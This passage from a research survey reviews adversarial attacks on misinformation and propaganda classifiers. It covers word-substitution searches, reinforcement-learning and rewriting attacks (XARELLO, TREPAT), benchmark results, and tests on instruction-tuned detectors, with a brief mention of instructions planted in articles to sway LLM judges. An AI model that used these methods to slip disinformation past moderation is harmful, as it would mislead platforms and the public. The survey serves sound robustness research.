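A greedy search can miss a good combination of changes. Suppose that replacing one word lowers a propaganda score from 0.95 to 0.80, while replacing another lowers it only to 0.85. The greedy program keeps the first change, even if the second would have allowed a further replacement that brought the score down to 0.40.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a proof that, for convolutional and recurrent text classifiers, a greedy attack achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible effect on the score. That may not be enough to move the score across the threshold and flip the label. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, such as BERT and GEMMA.

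Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partly altered texts at each step and extending all of them. Population methods keep a larger and more varied collection. In the genetic algorithm, each variant starts with one replaced word. The program repeatedly combines pairs of variants, favouring those with better scores, and replaces another word in each result. In particle swarm optimisation, each variant moves towards the best version it has reached and the best the whole group has reached.

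Yoo and colleagues compared these searches using the same substitutes and constraints. The figures below are for BERT on Yelp reviews, with substitutes from WordNet. W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, b the number of texts a beam search keeps, p the population size and g the number of rounds.

| Search | Queries grow in proportion to | Success rate | Queries per success |
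|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with ranked words | W × T | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy, trying every word at each step | W² × T | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | b × W² × T | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The particle swarm succeeded most often here, but it used 125 times as many queries as the ranked search. Across all of Yoo and colleagues' tests, its success rate was on average only 1.2 per cent higher than beam search's, and it used about six times as many queries. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and the ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences.

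The choice of permitted substitutes had a larger effect than the choice of search. With the same target classifier, reviews and ranked search, the success rate was 33 per cent for substitutes from word embeddings, 55 per cent for WordNet and 92 per cent for HowNet. TextFooler had looked better than the older genetic algorithm for a similar reason.

BeamAttack uses beam search to find texts that fool credibility classifiers. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024, *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*) entered it in a competition based on BODEGA and came second. The program keeps k partly altered texts and tries b options for the next word in each. If k is 2 and b is 6, it tests 12 texts and keeps the two with the best scores. It may also delete a word or leave it unchanged. The search continues until it has found h texts that flip the label, and the program then picks one using BLEURT.

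The wider search produced better scores but needed many more queries. Against BERT on propaganda, BeamAttack reached a BODEGA score of 0.69 with 1,373 queries per sentence, while BERT-ATTACK reached 0.43 with 80. On rumour threads, BeamAttack needed 10,619 queries. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that keeping 100 texts at a time would take 16,500 queries per sentence against their toughest victim, so they kept 60 instead. They also chose separate settings for each task and victim after trial runs, which gave BeamAttack an advantage over attacks run on default settings.

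BeamAttack hides a word before asking a language model for replacements, which Li and colleagues avoided in their cat and dog example. The suggestions fit the sentence but may be unrelated to the original word. In one fact-checking claim, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Fazla and colleagues explain that the search favours the word that changes the classifier's score most, even if the result makes no sense. This helps to explain why human raters classed 63 per cent of its fact-checking examples as changed in meaning and 30 per cent as nonsense.

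### An attack that learns from earlier attempts

The attacks described so far start from scratch with every text, keeping no record of which word replacements fooled the classifier before. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, consider this unrealistic because organisations that spread misinformation, such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, can gain experience of a platform's moderation over years. Their program, XARELLO, trains on one set of texts before attacking another.

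XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Each action replaces one token (a word or part of a word) with one of 20 candidates from BERT. The reward is 1 if the classifier's label flips. Otherwise, it is how far the score moved toward the other label, so lowering a propaganda score from 0.95 to 0.70 gives a reward of 0.25.

A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the highest-rated action at every later step. The state consists of the current text and the victim's verdict on the original. After each action, training moves the estimate closer to

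r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The second term is useful because flipping a label usually takes several replacements. It allows the network to give a high rating to a change that achieves little alone but makes a later flip possible.

During practice, XARELLO makes five attempts at each text, with up to five replacements per attempt, and goes through the practice set 20 times. It makes some choices at random so that it keeps trying new options. In the attack phase, the network no longer changes, and XARELLO makes the replacements with the highest ratings. It begins with short attempts and, if those fail, allows up to 50 replacements, or 250 for news articles and rumour threads.

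Przybyła and colleagues also ran the program without any practice, to separate the effect of learning from that of the rest of the design. These are the results with BERT as the victim, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO without practice | XARELLO after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.429 (80) | 0.360 (90) | 0.512 (30) |
| Fact checking | 0.535 (147) | 0.559 (74) | 0.773 (7) |
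| Rumours | 0.181 (774) | 0.145 (764) | 0.227 (632) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.601 (648) | 0.340 (600) | 0.341 (564) |

Practice made a large difference on short texts. On the fact-checking task, practice cut the number of queries from 74 to 7, and the attack flipped 99.5 per cent of the labels. Against the weaker BiLSTM, the attack needed five queries per claim, compared with 133 for BERT-ATTACK. A platform is much more likely to let someone post five similar messages than 133.

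Practice barely helped XARELLO against BERT on hyperpartisan news. An article can fill the network's limit of 512 tokens, which gives over 10,000 possible actions at each step, and five replacements are seldom enough to flip the label of a text that long. XARELLO therefore rarely received the full reward during practice. Przybyła and colleagues suggest allowing longer practice attempts, so the result may reflect these settings more than how well news classifiers withstand an experienced attacker.

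XARELLO's low query counts exclude the queries used for practice. The fact-checking practice set has 3,200 texts, and each pass takes between 5 and 25 queries per text, so 20 passes require between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. XARELLO saves about 139 queries per claim compared with BERT-ATTACK, so it would have to attack at least 2,300 claims to save as many queries as it used for practice. XARELLO is a more realistic test of what an experienced attacker can do than of the effort needed to gain that experience.

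An attacker could avoid sending those queries to the platform by practising on a copy of the classifier, but this would help only if the copy had the same weaknesses. Przybyła and colleagues say that adversarial examples work only against the model they were made for, but Fazla and colleagues say that an earlier beam-search attack, also called BeamAttack, produces examples that transfer well between models. A platform can also retrain its classifier, which might make what the attacker has learned out of date.

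Przybyła and colleagues read 67 propaganda examples that had fooled the classifier to see what XARELLO had learned. It often replaced parts of words, producing non-words that a hurried reader might miss, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". It also swapped emotional phrases for bland ones, turning "that type of injustice" into "work", and often chose "new" or "big" as a replacement. About half of these bland substitutions made the sentence ungrammatical. A sentence stripped of its loaded language may also no longer be propaganda, which would make its original label wrong.

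### Single words that flip many texts

XARELLO tends to use the same few replacements, which suggests that some words work against a classifier in many different texts. Xu and colleagues, the MIT group that proposed the measure ρ, found that many adversarial examples from existing attacks differed from the original by only one word. For TextFooler the share was 17 per cent on news topics and 49 per cent on film reviews, and for BAE it was 36 and 67 per cent. The same words kept recurring. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made a classifier label business stories as technology stories.

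A word's flip capability, κ(w), is the share of correctly classified texts whose label can be changed by replacing one word with w. The average of κ over the whole vocabulary is 1 − ρ. Measuring κ exactly meant trying each of about 30,000 words in every position of every text in a sample, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews.

On news topics, 95 per cent of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5 per cent of the texts. The most powerful 0.1 per cent, or about 30 words, could flip as many as 38.7 per cent. For film reviews, the corresponding figures were 12.4 and 49.4 per cent. These figures include replacements that make no sense, because κ does not measure meaning or grammar.

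Chandler's paper shows that a few words each flip the classifier's verdict on unusually many texts, so a tester who knows them can find a flip quickly. It also reports that 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all flips in some applications, but its figures don't support that. On news topics, the average word flips about 9 per cent of the texts, so 30 words out of 30,000 would account for only about 1 per cent of all flips even if each flipped every text.

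Xu and colleagues use this to test with less computation. They estimate κ from the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change in a word's embedding would affect the output. One gradient calculation for each position in a text gives a rough prediction for every word in the vocabulary, and the program then runs the classifier on only the most promising replacements. Their attack, SP-Attack, uses the 50 words with the highest estimates. A news text of 43 words has about 1.3 million single-word variants, but only 2,150 that use one of those 50 words.

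The single-word attack succeeded about as often as CLARE, an attack that can change several words. On news topics its success rate was less than two percentage points lower, and on film reviews it was higher, at 93.5 against 90.0 per cent. The word list has to be prepared only once for each classifier, but preparing it this way requires access to the model itself, so the method suits a developer who wants to test a classifier before release. An outsider would need an insider to leak the list, a possibility that Xu and colleagues raise.

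They tested classifiers for news topics, film reviews and hate speech, not for credibility. The BeamAttack results give some evidence that credibility classifiers have similar weaknesses. Among 6,503 successful examples, Fazla and colleagues found that the attack had introduced "facts" in 559 and "advertisement" in 488. They didn't measure how many texts either word alone could cause the classifier to change its decision on, so it isn't yet known whether a list of 50 words would work as well against a propaganda detector as it did against a classifier of film reviews.

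## How often do attacks succeed, and are larger models safer?

An attacker who can send unlimited queries usually succeeds. The baseline is the 2024 version of the BODEGA experiment, in which Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attack programs against four classifiers on four tasks, once untargeted and once targeted, for a total of 256 runs. The table gives the attack with the highest BODEGA score on each task in the untargeted runs, averaged over the four classifiers. The text lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*.

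| Task | Average length (words) | Best attack | BODEGA score | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda | 24 | Genetic | 0.49 | 84% | 887 |
| Fact checking | 41 | BERT-ATTACK | 0.57 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours | 320 | BERT-ATTACK | 0.25 | 62% | 860 |

### Why some tasks are easier to attack

Text length mainly affects the number of queries an attack needs. BERT-ATTACK needed 12 times as many queries for a news article as for a propaganda sentence, but it succeeded more often on the articles. A long text has more words to replace, and each replacement changes a smaller share of it.

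News articles and rumour threads are both long, but they gave very different results. BERT-ATTACK's semantic score was 0.63 on news and 0.42 on rumours. Articles are repetitive, so they keep their meaning better than threads when a few words change. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that many posts in a rumour thread carry their own hint about whether the news is credible, so the attacker has to alter a lot of them before the label changes. They also warn that the semantic score may be unreliable on the irregular language of tweets, which may partly explain the low score for rumours.

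For short texts, what the classifier relies on depends on the task. Propaganda detection depends on style, and a synonym can be enough to change the answer. In a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico, replacing "homes" with "houses" changed the verdict of the BiLSTM, a recurrent network. The fact-checking classifiers were sensitive to punctuation. One attack succeeded by changing a comma in the evidence to a question mark.

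Rumour detection looks like the safest task in the table because the table counts attacks in both directions. The appendix by Przybyła and colleagues also reports targeted runs, which count only flagged threads that then pass as credible. In those runs, BERT-ATTACK's average success rate on rumours was 89 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when both directions are counted. Against Gemma 7B, it flipped every rumour that the classifier had caught, using about 200 queries for each. The credible threads must therefore have been much harder to flip. These attacks changed the meaning badly, with a semantic score of 0.46, so many of the altered threads may have been useless to someone spreading rumours.

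For fact checking, the pattern is reversed. BERT-ATTACK's success rate was 83 per cent in the untargeted runs and 76 per cent in the targeted ones. This is probably because almost any change of detail can make a supported claim contradict its evidence, while making a refuted claim look supported requires a more specific change.

All these rates were measured with unlimited queries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection* repeated the untargeted test with a limit of 50 queries per text. Against BERT, the success rate of BERT-ATTACK fell from 70 to 35 per cent on propaganda, from 77 to 31 per cent on fact checking and from 44 to 5 per cent on rumours. On news it fell from 96 per cent to zero, because ranking the words used up all 50 queries before the program had replaced any. A version that picked words at random instead of ranking them changed the verdict on 11 per cent of the articles within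 the same limit.

### Are larger models safer?

The four classifiers in BODEGA differ widely in size. The BiLSTM has about one million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), BERT has about 110 million, and the two Gemma models have two billion and seven billion. The benchmark's table lists BERT at 340 million, but that is the size of a larger version than the one Przybyła and colleagues used.

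In the next table, the first number in each cell is the classifier's F-score on unaltered texts. The F-score combines the share of flagged texts that are non-credible with the share of non-credible texts that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect. The second number is the BODEGA score of the most successful targeted attack. A lower BODEGA score means a more robust classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
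|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.44 |

The BiLSTM is the least accurate and most vulnerable model on every task. Models larger than BERT are only slightly more accurate, if at all, and are not consistently more or less robust. On fact checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that attacks on Gemma are up to 27 per cent more successful. The success rate was 80 per cent for Gemma and 62 per cent for BERT, a difference unlikely to be due to chance given the roughly 200 false claims in the test. On news, Gemma was harder to attack than BERT.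 BERT-ATTACK flipped 95 per cent of the articles that BERT had correctly flagged but only 55 per cent of those that Gemma had, and it needed three times as many queries against Gemma.

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern large models are often more vulnerable than their predecessors. The targeted results on three tasks support this, though the gap on propaganda is small enough to be chance. The untargeted results support it less well. In those tests, Gemma 7B was the hardest model to attack on propaganda as well as news, and on fact checking it was more vulnerable than BERT by a smaller margin (0.58 against 0.53).

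Which model is more vulnerable also depends on the attack. In targeted fact checking, five of the eight attacks scored lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT. The difference was largest for DeepWordBug, which imitates typing errors and changed BERT's verdict on 27 per cent of the claims but Gemma 7B's on 3 per cent. Misspellings fooled both Gemma models much less often than BERT in this task. The separate finding that attacks were up to 27 per cent more successful against Gemma than against BERT depends on one strong attack that replaces whole words.

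Several differences besides size could explain the results. Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's parameters during training. To save computation, they trained the Gemma models with QLoRA, which stores the original parameters at reduced precision, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added ones. BERT and Gemma also differ in design and training text. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B are the only pair that differs mainly in size. The larger model was much more robust on news and about as robust as the smaller one on the other three tasks.

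BERT-ATTACK may also make BERT look more robust relative to other models, because its replacement words come from BERT and a classifier built on BERT may react less to them. This could account for part of the fact-checking result, but it cannot explain the rumour results, where the genetic algorithm, PWWS and TextFooler also scored higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT, although none of them uses BERT. Training BERT with QLoRA and attacking it again would be an easy way to test whether the training method contributes to the difference.

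A larger study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), removes some of the confusion by comparing models of many sizes trained in the same way. It covers classifiers from two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), each trained at least three times. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another a fiftieth of its size. On choosing the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. With Qwen2.5, size gave some protection on two tasks and none on spam.

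Howe and colleagues used much better controls than BODEGA and reached the same main conclusion, that making a classifier larger sometimes makes it more robust, depending on the task, but a developer cannot count on it. However, they did not test credibility classifiers, and their attacks add a string of 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text instead of rewording it. Their main attack also uses the model's internal gradients, which an outsider would not have.

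### Stronger attacks and human ratings

BODEGA's baseline used attacks published up to 2020. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition that invited teams to improve on that baseline. The organisers kept the four BODEGA tasks and added a fifth, in which a classifier decides whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. The victims were the BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The organisers had trained RoBERTa on adversarial examples to make it more robust, and they revealed this victim only a week before the deadline. They ranked the six teams that entered by average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and victim.

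The new attacks were far stronger by this measure. Against BERT, the best score on news rose from BERT-ATTACK's 0.60 to 0.91, and on rumours from 0.18 to 0.65. Rumour detection had therefore looked safe largely because the earlier attacks were weak. The winning team, OpenFact, combined several word-replacement programs and moved on to the next when one failed. Even against the specially trained RoBERTa, it changed 71 per cent of the answers on rumours and at least 93 per cent on every other task. Successful attacks can take many queries; TextTrojaners, the team behind BeamAttack, averaged more than 15,000 per rumour thread against the same model.

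The organisers then had people judge whether the altered texts kept their meaning, using 100 successful examples from each team's attack on the RoBERTa fact-checker. Two people rated each example, and a third settled disagreements. Initial agreement between raters was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), and the ratings nearly reversed the teams' ranking.

The last column of the table below multiplies the success rate by the share of examples that kept their meaning, to estimate how often an attack produced something a propagandist could use. The BODEGA score covers all 15 combinations, while the other figures are for fact checking against RoBERTa only.

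| Team | What it changed | BODEGA score | Success rate | Meaning kept | Success with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | characters and spaces | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | characters | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

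The three teams that altered characters scored far higher on the combined figure than the three that only replaced words. SINAI replaced letters with similar-looking characters, such as the letter l with the digit 1, and the raters accepted almost all of its examples even though the software highlighted the differences. OpenFact's examples often changed a date or a place, which changes the meaning of a factual claim.

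The organisers chose fact checking for the human ratings because small changes matter most there, so the reversal may be weaker on news articles. Przybyła and colleagues point out that the odd shapes of look-alike characters may make readers distrust a message. A platform could also convert many of those characters back to ordinary ones before classifying the text. The ratings still show that a success rate near 100 per cent can greatly exaggerate the danger, since about nine in ten of the winning team's "successes" on these claims had lost the original meaning.

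### Instruction-tuned models and transferred attacks

The classifiers discussed so far all learned their task from labelled examples. Many newer systems instead ask a general-purpose model, trained to follow instructions, whether an article is real or fake. This is called zero-shot classification when the model is given no examples. Such a model has not learned the accidental patterns of one training set, so it might be harder to fool.

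Tahmasebi and colleagues found some support for this idea. They had a language model rewrite real articles in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone, then compared a trained RoBERTa classifier with two zero-shot models. The figures are F-scores in per cent.

| Classifier | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
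| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

On PolitiFact, a collection of mostly political stories, Llama lost only 5 points and ended ahead of RoBERTa, which lost 21.5. That is a real advantage, though the test set has only 90 articles. On the celebrity stories in GossipCop, the small losses are weak evidence of robustness, because Llama was hardly better than guessing before the attack and had little room to fall. RoBERTa remained ahead there even after losing more.

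A harsher test produced much larger losses. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three zero-shot models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on articles rewritten in the style of a named publisher. Fake stories imitated CNN or The New York Times, and real ones imitated the tabloids National Enquirer or The Sun. Across three datasets, average accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 per cent of its original value. On LUN, a dataset of unreliable news, the most damaging of the four sets of rewritten articles reduced Llama's accuracy from 87 per cent to 37 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve.

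The models also remained confident when they were wrong. On LUN their average confidence stayed near 95 per cent, so a platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would have missed most of these errors. Some of the lost accuracy comes from real news written in a tabloid style, but Singh and colleagues did not report errors on real and fake articles separately, so we don't know how much. Errors on real news are of little use to someone who wants a false story to pass.

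Neither of these studies let an attacker search for a particular model's weaknesses. It takes less effort to transfer an attack, which means finding adversarial examples for one classifier and trying them on another. Przybyła and colleagues expect examples that fool one BERT-based classifier to fool others, but BODEGA did not test this.

Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, tested whether attacks that fool small classifiers also fool GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model released in 2024. They adapted TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK to Ukrainian and attacked three trained classifiers. Their data included 3,800 Telegram posts that annotators had checked for manipulation techniques such as loaded language and appeals to fear. For each combination of attack and dataset, they then gave GPT-4o 600 altered texts that had fooled a classifier, with a few solved cases in the prompt.

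On the Telegram posts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 73.1 per cent for TextFooler's examples and from 72.0 to 64.2 per cent for BERT-ATTACK's. All of these examples had fooled the classifier they were made for, so if the attacks had transferred perfectly, GPT-4o would have had hardly any correct answers left, but it lost roughly one in ten. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Accuracy fell by 15 points on customer reviews with TextFooler, but by 0.8 points on news headlines.

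Even the modest losses may overstate how well the attacks transfer to GPT-4o. Mudryi and Ignatenko checked samples by hand and found only 36 to 51 per cent of the two attacks' replacements acceptable in both grammar and meaning, so some of GPT-4o's changed answers may have been correct. But the test also understates GPT-4o's vulnerability, because nobody searched for examples that would fool GPT-4o itself. An attacker who could query it directly would probably do better than one who reuses examples that fooled smaller models.

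Instruction-following models also have a weakness that a trained BERT classifier lacks. They process their instructions and the article they are assessing as one stream of text, so an attacker can put instructions in the article. Wei and colleagues describe such attacks on models that act as judges, as well as short phrases that distort the verdict and carry over from one judge to another. A larger model that understands text better could still follow a planted instruction, so resistance to synonym substitutions would not show that it is safer overall.

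None of these studies ran a BODEGA-style search against the strongest models of 2026. The open models they tested have at most 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, the most capable model tested, was given only examples created by attacking other models. Today's best systems may well resist synonyms and misspellings better than Gemma 7B did, but the results for older models don't justify assuming that they do. A useful test would attack one of these systems directly on the four BODEGA tasks, with a realistic limit on queries and with people checking that the altered texts keep their meaning.

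## What happens when a language model rewrites the text?

Attacks such as BERT-ATTACK replace words one at a time without changing the sentence's structure, so many of the results read like mistakes. A language model can instead rewrite the whole sentence. In an example from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, a small model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The new version keeps only five of the original eleven words, but it means much the same and would not make a reader suspicious.

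Rewriting tests a classifier differently from word replacement. A classifier may withstand one or two replacements because the rest of the sentence still contains clues that the text isn't credible, but a rewrite can remove all of those clues at once. Rewriting also rarely leaves the broken grammar that might make a reader suspicious.

Limits on the number of edits also stop being informative. The two food-price sentences are six word edits apart, but four replacements are enough to produce "The recent fall of rebel forces is resulting in widespread relief". Any limit that allows the faithful paraphrase therefore also allows this unrelated sentence about a war. Certificates stated in edit distance have the same problem.

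### How TREPAT builds an attack

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, who also developed XARELLO, presented a rewriting attack called TREPAT at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. In early trials, they found that a complete rephrasing rarely makes a good adversarial example, because it changes far more of the text than is needed to flip the label. TREPAT therefore splits rephrasings into pieces and uses only some of them.

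TREPAT first cuts the text into fragments, because small language models tend to drop parts of a long passage. It cuts at line breaks, sentence ends and, in long sentences, punctuation marks. A language model then writes several rephrasings of each fragment. TREPAT compares each rephrasing with the original, using the standard algorithm for edit distance, and separates the differences into individual changes. The food-price example contains three: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, because these often come from a phrase that has moved elsewhere in the sentence. It also discards any change that covers more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text.

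TREPAT then combines the remaining changes using beam search, submitting each variant to the victim and keeping the five that have moved the score furthest. If it runs out of changes before the label flips, the language model rephrases the best variant so far and the process starts again.

A small language model is enough for the attack. The researchers compared six open models of one to nine billion parameters, and the smallest did best on rumours and news. The differences were slight, so they chose OLMo 7B for its openness. Asking for an informal rewrite of news and encyclopaedia text, or a formal rewrite of tweets, worked a little better than asking for a plain paraphrase.

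### Results with 50 queries

The researchers ran two versions of TREPAT under the 50-query limit, one that submits whole rephrasings and one that combines small changes. The table shows BODEGA scores against BERT, with success rates in brackets. The random-order version of BERT-ATTACK skips ranking words.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, random order | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
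|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.23 (35%) | 0.23 (35%) | 0.16 (56%) | 0.23 (39%) |
| Fact checking | 0.23 (31%) | 0.12 (17%) | 0.38 (64%) | 0.33 (44%) |
| Rumours | 0.03 (5%) | 0.03 (6%) | 0.10 (17%) | 0.12 (14%) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.00 (0%) | 0.07 (11%) | 0.26 (30%) | 0.17 (19%) |

TREPAT's advantage is largest on long texts. A propaganda sentence is short enough for BERT-ATTACK to rank the words and still try some replacements, so the two programs tie. In a 700-word news article, replacing one word rarely makes much difference, but TREPAT can test a whole rephrased sentence with a single query.

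Across all four victims, a version of TREPAT had the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and victim, counting the tie. However, its lead on news is less secure than it looks in the table. Against Gemma 2B, random-order BERT-ATTACK flipped 28 per cent of the articles and TREPAT only 23 per cent. TREPAT still had a slightly higher BODEGA score, 0.20 to 0.19, because its examples had higher semantic scores. The lead also depends on the query cap, as BeamAttack had the advantage when the researchers allowed 250 queries.

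The two versions of TREPAT show how much the choice of measure matters. On propaganda, whole rephrasings changed Gemma 7B's answer on 75 per cent of the sentences, but their BODEGA score was only 0.16. This was partly because the character score penalises thorough rewriting, but the semantic score was also low, at 0.41, which suggests that many of the rephrasings had lost some of the meaning.

In TREPAT's fact-checking tests, whole rephrasings changed BERT's answer on 64 per cent of the claims and Gemma 7B's on 55 per cent. With the same cap, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 31 per cent against BERT and 33 per cent against Gemma. This fits the suspicion that BERT-ATTACK makes BERT look more robust than it is in comparisons with larger models.

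The test limits TREPAT to a realistic number of queries, but it unrealistically returns the victim's score for each one. Wei and colleagues call for tests that restrict both the number of queries and the feedback.

### What two linguists made of the examples

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful examples. Each pair contained one from TREPAT and one from the best rival attack on the same text, and the linguists did not know which was which. Where they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning in 64 per cent of cases on propaganda, 66 per cent on fact checking, 69 per cent on rumours and 75 per cent on news. They chose it as more natural in 53, 40, 52 and 59 per cent of cases, in the same order. When both linguists judged the same pair and both chose a side, they agreed 75 per cent of the time about meaning and 63 per cent about naturalness. Guessing would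 give about 50 per cent agreement, so the small differences in naturalness are weak evidence.

The examples show why TREPAT was preferred for preserving meaning. BERT-ATTACK changed "Sleipnir has eight legs" to "six legs", which is a different claim, while TREPAT wrote "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number. In a propaganda sentence about the Guardian retreating from a story, BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper's name with "forward". TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data".

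TREPAT's typical fault is repetition, as in "an american 1986 american movie", which probably lost it votes for naturalness on fact checking. The language models also replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, most of which the program's filters rejected. This is a handicap for an attack that rewrites misinformation, where crude or sensitive wording is common.

The linguists' preferences are relative, so they can prefer an example to BERT-ATTACK's even if it doesn't preserve the meaning. One fact-checking text gives evidence that the San Francisco 49ers selected the player Colin Kaepernick in 2011, followed by the claim that he starts for that team. TREPAT's version repeats that he "was selected by the 2011 nfl draft" and drops the team from the evidence, so it is reasonable for a classifier to stop treating the claim as supported.

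### Restyling without any search

A propagandist could also have a language model rewrite an article once and then post it. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how well this works. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, a tabloid, and gave the results to 13 detectors. The rewriting did not use any detector's answers. The table shows F-scores, in per cent, for four of the detectors before and after the rewriting.

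| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The largest drop was 38 percentage points, or 54 per cent of the original score, for Llama 2 on LUN. Later papers often misquote this as a drop of up to 38 per cent. Among detectors trained on the task, the largest drop was 32 points.

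Rewriting hurt trained detectors slightly on GossipCop and severely on LUN. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on LUN learn to depend on style. LUN's fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a recognisable style, and its test articles come from publishers not in the training data.

Zero-shot models' performance fell more than that of trained models on PolitiFact and GossipCop. Tahmasebi and colleagues found the opposite when they changed the sentiment of articles. Using a model without task-specific training therefore doesn't reliably protect against restyling.

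Wu and colleagues restyled both real and fake articles, but their F-scores do not show how many of the new errors were fake stories that passed as real. Tahmasebi and colleagues counted errors on real and fake stories separately for Llama 3.1 8B. Before rewriting, the model caught 267 of the 792 fake stories in the GossipCop test set. It missed 128 of those 267 when they were rewritten in a neutral tone, compared with 26 in a positive tone and 34 in a negative one. Of the 633 real stories it had originally accepted, it flagged 81 as fake when they were rewritten in a neutral tone, 260 in a positive tone and 299 in a negative one. Llama seems to treat a neutral tone as a sign that a story is true, and strong positive or negative feeling as a sign that it is fake.

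Singh and colleagues compared articles with neutral and sensational rewrites of them. Sensational or emotional rewriting cut the accuracy of three zero-shot models to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original value. Neutral rewriting did little harm to the match between confidence and accuracy, and it slightly raised accuracy on GossipCop. But if a neutral tone makes a model accept more real and fake articles alike, accuracy can rise even as more fake stories pass, because the model also gets more real ones right.

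The only evidence on much stronger models comes from *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026), which covers only real articles. Lai had 50 true celebrity stories rewritten in the style of hard news and asked four models whether each version was real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 10 per cent of the stories fake both before and after the rewrite. For GPT-5.2 the share rose from 22 to 32 per cent, although a sober style should have lowered it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either version.

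These models may depend less on surface style than the smaller ones do, but the sample is small and the answers are unstable. When Lai gave DeepSeek the same 249 wrongly flagged articles again, with its randomness setting at zero, it changed its answer on 94. Changes of one or two articles in ten after a rewrite could therefore be noise. None of these studies gave the four models fake stories in a reputable style, the test that matters most for moderation.

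### Retelling a claim over several rounds

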